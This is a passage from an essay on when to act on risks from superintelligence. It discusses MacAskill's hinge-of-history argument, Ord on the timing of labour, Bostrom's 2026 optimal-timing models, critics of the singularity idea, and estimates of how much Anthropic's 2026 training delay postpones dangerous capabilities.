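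A single average can also hide what is at stake. F is 0.1 if every surviving future is mildly good, but also if there is a 55 per cent chance of the best future and a 45 per cent chance of one so full of suffering that it is worth −1. In the first case, people should look for ways to make a decent world better. In the second, they should concentrate on preventing the cruel outcome, and if they could not prevent it, they would have much less reason to be glad of survival.

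The objection about scale therefore means that the number 36 fails as a measurement, but it weakens particular proposals less. Someone who values a vast civilisation among the stars and someone who wants a modest and contented one can both oppose giving one person permanent control of every army, and both can want decisions about the rights of digital minds to stay open to revision. They will disagree about how fast to settle the galaxy, and a low estimate of F is of little use on such questions to anyone who does not already share the moral view behind it.

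## Whether to act now or later

People who agree about which futures would be best may still have good reason to leave the work to later generations. People need to work on a large future event now only if waiting would lose something. For example, the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Few events are more certain or matter to more people, but nobody needs to work on it this year, because later generations will have plenty of time and will know far more.

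One reason to act now is that some preparations take a long time. A vaccine factory takes years to build, however much money a government has once an epidemic starts. Another reason is that some choices are only available early, as when a town has to decide whether to build on its last open land. People now may also have influence that later people will lack. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that decisions about protocols made when few people used the internet still shape it today.

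### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. He gave little argument for the hinge claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) made it precise enough to test and concluded that it is probably false.

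MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of money or labour directly at that time. The hinge of history hypothesis is that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "among the very most influential" as "among the top million".

Influence in this sense depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer whose choice of valley decided the future of humanity would have lived at a pivotal time but had no influence, because he could not have known what was at stake. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would have had great influence, even if she never used it. The definition also excludes money that people invest and pass on. Otherwise earlier people would nearly always count as more influential, since they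 could leave their savings to whoever lived at a better time.

MacAskill's first argument starts from how many people there could be. Like Bostrom, he allows for 10¹⁶ future people on Earth alone. If humanity also settles one in a thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion stars on the same scale, there will be 10²⁴. Before looking at any evidence, a person should think she is no more likely than anyone else to be among the million most influential people, so her probability of being one of them is 10⁶/10²⁴, or 1 in a million trillion. That is roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion people are to come, the probability is 1 in 100 million.

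Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. To get from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI deserve much more weight than a good trial. He thinks an error in the reasoning is more likely, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that it wasn't shuffled.

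MacAskill also suspects bias, because people notice the importance of what is happening around them. His example is Li Si, a minister who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rest of China because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example weakens his argument, because Li Si exaggerated but was right that his time was important. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty fell within about fifteen years, a single empire remained the model for Chinese government for two thousand years.

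### Evidence about the present

The usual reply is that we know a lot about where we are in history. We live on one planet, near the beginning, during very fast growth, and perhaps shortly before machines overtake us. MacAskill considers fast growth the best argument for the hypothesis. Such growth cannot last, because after 10,000 years at even 2 per cent a year, the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to encounter one when they are inventing things quickly.

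Observing that we live during fast growth greatly raises the probability that ours is the most influential century, even without detailed reasoning about technology. Suppose history has 10 million centuries to come, so that any one of them has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most influential, and only 100 of them will have fast growth. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century is one of those 100, each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 10,000 times higher.

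Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century is the one in which machines surpass people, and a 50 per cent chance that this happens in the present century, should put the chance that this century is the most influential at 5 per cent. MacAskill would ask how anyone could know the first figure, and a sceptic who puts it at 1 in 1,000 gets only 1 in 2,000. But the first figure is about which events matter most in any civilisation's history, not about our own place in that history, so the enormous number of future people is no reason to make it tiny. I think the low starting probability is a good reason to check the arguments about AI carefully, but not a substitute for checking them.

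MacAskill's better objection is that fast growth does not distinguish this century from the next few. That doubt was reasonable in 2020, but it is weaker now that AI does much of the work of AI research and some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved, and criticises both of his arguments. One objection is that the argument from a low starting probability relies on an unusual version of the hypothesis. Parfit compared the next few centuries with the rest of history, whereas MacAskill compares individual people and considers only futures with an astronomical number of people.

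Uncertainty about how long the future will last affects the probability that this century is the most influential. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that history has only 10 centuries left, and that otherwise it has 10 million. Averaging the probabilities for the two cases gives 0.1 × 1/10 + 0.9 × 1/10,000,000, or about 1 in 100. Averaging the number of centuries instead gives about 9 million, which wrongly suggests a probability of 1 in 9 million. Nearly all of the 1 in 100 comes from the short future, which MacAskill's wording excludes. A donor deciding when to spend can't exclude it, because in a short future there may be nobody left to receive her savings.

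### Growing knowledge and patient saving

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has risen with knowledge and will probably keep rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was part of the natural order. We would rather he had left his money to us than spent it on what he thought was good. Even since 1970, scientists have developed the idea of nuclear winter, and philosophers have made the ethics of future populations a serious field. People in 2200 may see our priorities much as we see those of 1600.

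However, knowledge helps only if the important decisions are still open. Suppose people fifty years from now could use a dollar ten times as well as we can, but there is a 95 per cent chance that the important decisions about AI will already be permanent. A dollar left to them is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or half as much as a dollar spent now. The person in 1600 faced no such deadline, so the comparison with him supports waiting only if we don't face one either.

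If we don't expect a singularity soon, the case for saving is strong. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns on investment are one percentage point higher than economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy rises about sevenfold over the same period. The 17,000-fold figure is the relevant one for buying medicine, but the sevenfold figure is a better guide for anyone who wants to influence laws or technology, because other people will also have more to spend on influencing them.

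The next table uses the same rates of return. The last column gives the minimum probability that the opportunity will still be open if saving is to do as much good as spending now. This assumes that influence depends on a fund's share and that later people spend no more wisely than people do now.

| Time saved | Growth of the money | Growth of its share | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 91% |
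| 50 years | 11 times | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 200 years | 17,000 times | 7.3 times | 14% |

Over ten years, even a 10 per cent chance that the opportunity disappears favours spending now. Patient saving works best for people who think the transition is either centuries away or unlikely to determine much. MacAskill also counts recruiting and educating other altruists as investment, and these can bring benefits much sooner.

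### Ord on the timing of work

A fund can wait for the first signs of danger and then spend everything, but it cannot quickly turn that money into trained people. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord looked at how the value of work depends on when people do it. One of the five effects he considered favours waiting.

One reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spent 1985 designing safeguards for the AI of the time, which mostly followed handwritten rules, would have produced little that anyone could use on a language model.

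Course setting is a reason to start early. A captain who turns her ship by one degree at the start of a 600-mile voyage ends up about ten miles from where she would have been, but if she turns with 60 miles to go, the difference is about one mile. A research field is similar, because changing its direction is easier before people have built careers and laboratories around the old one.

Self-improvement and growth also take time to produce results. Suppose the transition is twelve years away. A researcher who works alone until then contributes twelve years of work. If she spends the first two years training four others, and all five work for the remaining ten, they contribute fifty. If the transition were only two years away, training the same four people would contribute nothing, because they would be ready just as the work ended.

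The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. If a problem takes five one-year experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, hiring more people won't solve it in less than five years.

Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the work on specific risks until later. That decade has passed, and by his reasoning someone who expects the transition within a few years should now lean towards direct work. There is still time to build institutions if one expects it in 2060.

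Few people can be confident of either date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that this uncertainty should affect what each person does and, even more, how a community divides its work. A five-year training programme is wasted if the transition comes in three years. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, it is still worth some people running one, but it would be foolish for everybody to.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists an objection that extends the argument from nearsightedness. If safety work is best done just before somebody builds dangerous AI, developers might do best to get as close to it as they can, stop, and do the work then. This plan works only if developers can stop, their rivals stop too, and each can check that the others have, so somebody has to negotiate the terms and build the means of checking beforehand.

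### Leaving problems to future AI

Progress in AI is another reason to wait. Even if AI research effort grows only as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their conservative scenario, a philosopher who spends this year on a hard puzzle in ethics may do only what a future AI could do in a few seconds. Many people who expect superintelligence conclude that alignment is the only problem worth working on, because they think aligned machines could solve every other problem and nothing else will matter if alignment fails.

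MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view. They use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Losing control to AI is one. Others are new weapons, seizures of power by the people who control AI, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and the effect of AI on how well societies reason. They accept that aligned superintelligence could deal with some of these, but give two reasons why others must be dealt with before it arrives.

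Some dangers will arrive before an aligned superintelligence that could defend everyone against them. AI that helps a terrorist design a virus does not have to be superintelligent, and it may come years earlier. Factories would need time to make enough protective suits, and builders would need time to fit public rooms with ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, even if a superintelligence produced a brilliant plan during the epidemic.

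Other solutions are possible only beforehand, and agreements to share power are the clearest case. Suppose two countries are racing to develop superintelligence, and the winner will be able to take all the resources of the solar system. Each country values having everything at 100, half at 90 and nothing at 0, since even half would be more than it could use for a very long time. While each has an even chance of winning, racing has an expected value of 50 and an agreement to divide the resources equally is worth 90, so both should sign.

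Now suppose one country gets so far ahead that it is certain to win. It would get 100 without an agreement and 90 with one, so it has no selfish reason to sign. In this example, a deal is possible only until one side's chance of winning passes 90 per cent. After that, superintelligence would not help, because the leader would not want even a perfectly drafted treaty.

The winner could break a signed agreement, so the countries would need a way to enforce it that the winner could not easily remove. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that none of them can go ahead alone. That would take years of construction and diplomacy, and it would do little to reassure a country outside the group.

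The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for agreeing early. It forbids any nation to claim the Moon, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed it more than two years before anyone landed there. But it did not settle clearly who would own minerals that a company dug up, a question few people needed answered in 1967. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they mine in space. The negotiators agreed on the broad rules while they still could, but they did not look far enough ahead on the details.

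The rights of digital minds show how part of a challenge can wait. Wiser advisers might answer the questions that MacAskill and Moorhouse raise about copied minds, such as what counts as death for them, better than we can. But companies may build such minds before anyone has an answer, and the minds' owners would profit from training them to deny that they have interests. A temporary, easily revised rule would protect the minds in the meantime and leave the philosophical questions for later.

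### What early attention achieved

People have been thinking about the singularity long enough to judge some of the early work. Vinge presented his 1993 paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for researchers, investors and enthusiasts. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers held a panel on the long-term future of AI, whose members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience in 2014.

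The technical work of those years fits Ord's account of nearsightedness. Much of it concerned idealised machines that reason from explicit goals, whereas developers now train systems on huge amounts of text and often can't say what goals the systems have learned. MacAskill wrote in 2020 that people could have done little about misaligned AI a few decades earlier, and that only the success of deep learning had shown what kind of technical work was needed.

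The period's ideas and people lasted better. Researchers still use concepts such as existential risk and instrumental convergence, and when companies and governments began to take AI safety seriously, they could hire people who had already thought about it for years. This fits Ord's argument that early work is better at building a field than at solving its problems. It is hard to say how much later the field would have appeared without that work. Good had described the basic danger in 1965, and somebody would surely have noticed it again once the machines became impressive.

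The more serious charge is that all this attention sped up the race. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. They met the investor Peter Thiel through the event. He was one of the main funders of the institute that ran it, and he became one of DeepMind's first important backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI the following year, partly because they did not want Google to control the technology. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of general AI, in part by helping DeepMind get funded.

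Altman may have been teasing a critic, and the chain of events does not show how much difference the Summit made. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere. The breakthrough that led the industry to invest in neural networks came from the University of Toronto in 2012 and had nothing to do with the singularity movement. The supply of chips, data and trained engineers also limited progress, so starting one company a year earlier would have brought powerful AI forward by less than a year.

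Even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefits, though, because the time lost just before the transition is time when many people would be working on safety. Suppose the early movement brought the transition forward by six months, and 2,000 people would have worked on safety during that time. The field would lose 1,000 person-years of work. If the movement also meant that 500 more people worked on safety throughout the last four years before the transition, the field would gain 2,000 person-years, leaving it 1,000 ahead. If the movement brought the transition forward by a full year, the loss would equal the gain. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

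The charge is a stronger argument against what people did in 2010 than against doing similar things now. In 2010 DeepMind's founders needed an investor willing to back an idea that most experts thought absurd, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Investors are unlikely to learn anything new from another conference on the dangers of superintelligence. The charge applies more strongly to founding another leading company to make AI safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

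### The six-week delay of 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He also said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

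The AI Futures Project estimated in its model that Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company will use them when it trains the new model.

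Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
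| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, it makes sense that a rule applying to every AI model would have a larger effect than a single delay, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and its effects add up.

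A delay can also do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, the benefit lasts for as long as the model is worth stealing, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have without the delay. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic used the time this way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

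Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two, but none of these measures comes close to that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. American companies are only six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

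People who disagree about when to act could still support preparing the means to slow down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. In their letter, which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* prints in full, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Such tools would have to let each country check what the others were doing with their chips, and nobody has built them. If the tools take two years to develop, and superintelligence arrives in late 2028, as in the most aggressive forecast, work that starts in 2027 will finish too late.

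## What the case is worth to people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, many of those who die each day before it arrives would miss out on a much longer life. If Anthropic's six-week delay put off the cures by 2 to 3 days, which is Lifland's estimate for dangerous capabilities, between 340,000 and 510,000 people would die in the meantime. Someone who cares mainly about people now living may therefore see the singularity as a reason to hurry.

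### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. His models count only people alive now. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. A roulette player is healthy and risks death for nothing, while a heart patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation.

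His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

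(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends on the cure for ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent, counting quality as well as length of life.

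Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a 97 per cent risk. He told a critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy on the given assumptions. It does not account for who gains and who loses, and it counts a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as one of 40, which few people would do. Most of us, for example, would refuse a coin toss that would either double our remaining years or kill us immediately.

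### The best date

A patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The first term counts the years a person can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is

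t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or today if this is negative.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so the average loss across everyone is also about 2 points. Because the gain and loss nearly balance, the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year cuts it by 5 points while the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, and the best wait is more than nine years.

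Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. He first discounts later years by 3 per cent a year, so a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this one. He then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. Finally, he gives extra years diminishing value, using a formula from health economics under which a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The waits are Bostrom's figures and assume that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. The second column, derived from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if waiting would not improve safety.

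| What people value | Highest risk worth taking | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years less | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

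Discounting undermines the 97 per cent figure the most, because it reduces the value of a 1,400-year life to that of about 33 years. People who dismiss future generations because the far future counts for little therefore can't also count their own very long lives at full value.

The pace of safety work matters as much as the starting risk. Waits are longest when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes only 1 per cent of it each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately when all years count equally, but to wait 29 years when later years count less. Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the risk, so the model cannot give an actual date.

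The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the first formula, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait about four years. At the same rate of decline, an 80-year-old with eight years left should want an immediate launch at any risk below 54 per cent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should generally prefer an earlier date.

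### Hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general human-level work, because they can then test that system and use it to help them. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. For starting risks of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause in this version lasts 1.3 years. When he also lets people choose how fast to reach that stage, speeding up is often the best choice in the model. He uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the advice to reach that stage quickly and then pause.

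The advice to hurry and then pause is dangerous if people only hurry. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and capable systems are five years away. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year and nobody pauses before launch, the risk at launch is about 12 per cent. If developers could build the systems immediately and then paused for 1.3 years, the risk would be about 10 per cent and people would get the benefits almost four years sooner. If developers built them immediately and did not pause, the risk would be 20 per cent.

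Bostrom would prefer a leading developer to use up its lead on a pause, which requires no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong, such as research moving to military programmes or less careful countries, or a temporary ban becoming permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

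Better medicine would make it easier to wait for superintelligence. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years without it, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to be alive then. One commenter fairly complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it is the obvious alternative. For people who want a long life, research on ageing is useful in itself and also allows more time for safety work.

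### The contrast with 2003

"Astronomical Waste" implies that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than one part in a billion. In the 2026 model, with a risk of 20 per cent, the same delay has to cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, which is 20 million times as much.

Bostrom wrote in the discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, so he has not replaced one conclusion with the other. He wrote that the view may be part of a more plausible one, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He left for later work the question of which date is best if future generations count.

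Both views favor safety work that does not delay the transition. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would add 14 years to the average life expectancy of everyone alive if success gives people 1,400 more years, and about five months if they would live only 40 more years anyway. Across 8 billion people, even the smaller figure comes to 3.2 billion years of life. The transition therefore remains a very large issue even if future generations are not counted. The person-affecting view mostly removes the argument for waiting a long time.

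### Consent, children and posterity

The paper alarmed people who had learned to worry about AI partly from Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but the developers of superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, and he proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

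Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thought the analysis lets a planner who adds up years of life choose the date of the operation, and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from knowing the odds, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This answers the charge that the calculation is useless, but it does not meet Häggström's demand, because nobody is arranging to ask the patients.

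Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, and people's answers might change if they were old or ill. Still, governments usually need some evidence of what people want before they take risks on their behalf.

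Parents may care more about their children's lives than their own. Bostrom accepts that this favours a later launch, since children can wait longer. But people also love their parents and grandparents, who cannot wait, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. His reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want to have grandchildren, or want humanity to continue after them. An early death for everyone would defeat those wishes, even for people who don't value the welfare of future people for its own sake.

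Even weak wishes of this kind would lead people to accept a much longer delay, at least in the version of the first timing model where success brings more than a thousand years of life. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of posterity. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and delays the launch until 11 years from now, when the risk is about 6 per cent instead of the 19 or so at eight months.

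Another commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer it, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the second option produces extremely unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations outside the model, which also shows that life expectancy alone can settle little.

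Average life expectancy can also rise when most people gain nothing. If only one person in ten received the new treatments, the average after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. Launching would still raise the average at any risk of death below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk without any benefit. Other commenters noted that death is the worst outcome in the models, although a superintelligence controlled by cruel people could inflict something worse.

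### Wealth, risk aversion and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models the same choice in terms of economic growth. He assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use it before switching it off for good. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption.

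Using AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and their lives are worth more in comparison. How soon society should stop using AI depends on how quickly this happens, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2, all later doublings together add only as much as the first.

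| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A modest change in how people value money cuts the acceptable risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 25. At a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 1 in 7, because money can add only a limited amount to a person's wellbeing.

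Longer life raises the risk worth taking because extra years are the same kind of good that extinction takes away, and they don't lose value as people get richer. Jones found that if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, an extinction risk of roughly 25 to 30 per cent could be worth taking even at the higher coefficients. The limit would be 50 per cent if people valued all years equally, but his model discounts later ones.

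Jones and Bostrom use different models but agree that longer lives would justify more risk than greater wealth would. If superintelligence would mainly make people richer, those now alive should accept a risk of only a few per cent, which is below several published estimates of the danger from AI. The argument for taking a large risk depends on superintelligence ending ageing soon enough to help people who are already old. That is one of the less certain benefits, because medical trials take years.

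### From "if" to "then"

Other critics think that people alive today lose out from the whole discussion because it draws attention away from problems they already have. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this complaint in *If and Then* (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that writers often begin with a conditional, such as "if machines could copy human minds, then we would have to decide how the copies should vote". Because the second half describes a problem that seems to need an answer now, the reader stops asking whether the "if" is true and attends to a future that may never happen instead of the present. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource and thought ethicists were wasting it on incredible futures while real technologies went unexamined.

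An expected value calculation partly guards against this mistake because it includes the probability of the "if" in the result. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that minds will be copied this century, the voting problem counts for a tenth of what it would if copying were certain. Nordmann's criticism applies to writers who state the probability at the start but forget it by the time they reach their conclusions.

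In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache replied that a rule against speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important ethical projects. She argued that ethicists should decide what to study by asking what people value most, and not only how likely a scenario is. This seems right as a general principle, since governments plan for epidemics and floods that may never come. However, it does not determine how much attention an unlikely scenario should get, and Nordmann's point was that attention is limited.

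The objection has also held up better for some technologies than for others. Nordmann wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement, and two decades later people still don't have microscopic robots in their blood. Ethicists working on the rights of enhanced people in 2007 could have found more urgent work. It was also early to be studying machines that do research, but such machines have since become much more probable.

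### The movements behind the idea

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics through a shared ambition to create superior beings and a perfected society. They argue that this ambition drives the race to build general AI, that the race concentrates power and harms marginalised groups, and that talk of safety and benefit to humanity helps companies avoid accountability.

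The early links between the Singularity Summit, DeepMind and OpenAI partly support their account of who funded the race. The argument from origins is weaker, because a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Many people who worry about superintelligence also belong to none of the seven movements, and Good described an intelligence explosion before most of those movements existed.

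Gebru and Torres recommend that engineers build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Many people who fear superintelligence would welcome the same rule. The two camps disagree more about the reason for the rule than about the rule itself, and a law requiring developers to show what a system is for and how they tested it could serve both.

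Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the singularity should guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to reorganise their buildings and their staff's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, so institutions would have time to adapt.

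They also think that estimates of existential risk are too poorly grounded to guide governments. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, such as better defences against hackers. They are wary of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, since this would create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

Hospitals and courts have continued to change slowly since 2025, which supports part of this view. But the argument about adoption applies least to AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it and where AI now does much of the research. If the danger comes from what happens inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Resilience is still good advice, because it helps people now and would also help in a fast transition.

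### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis later. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits, and then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

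In experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about those harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another.

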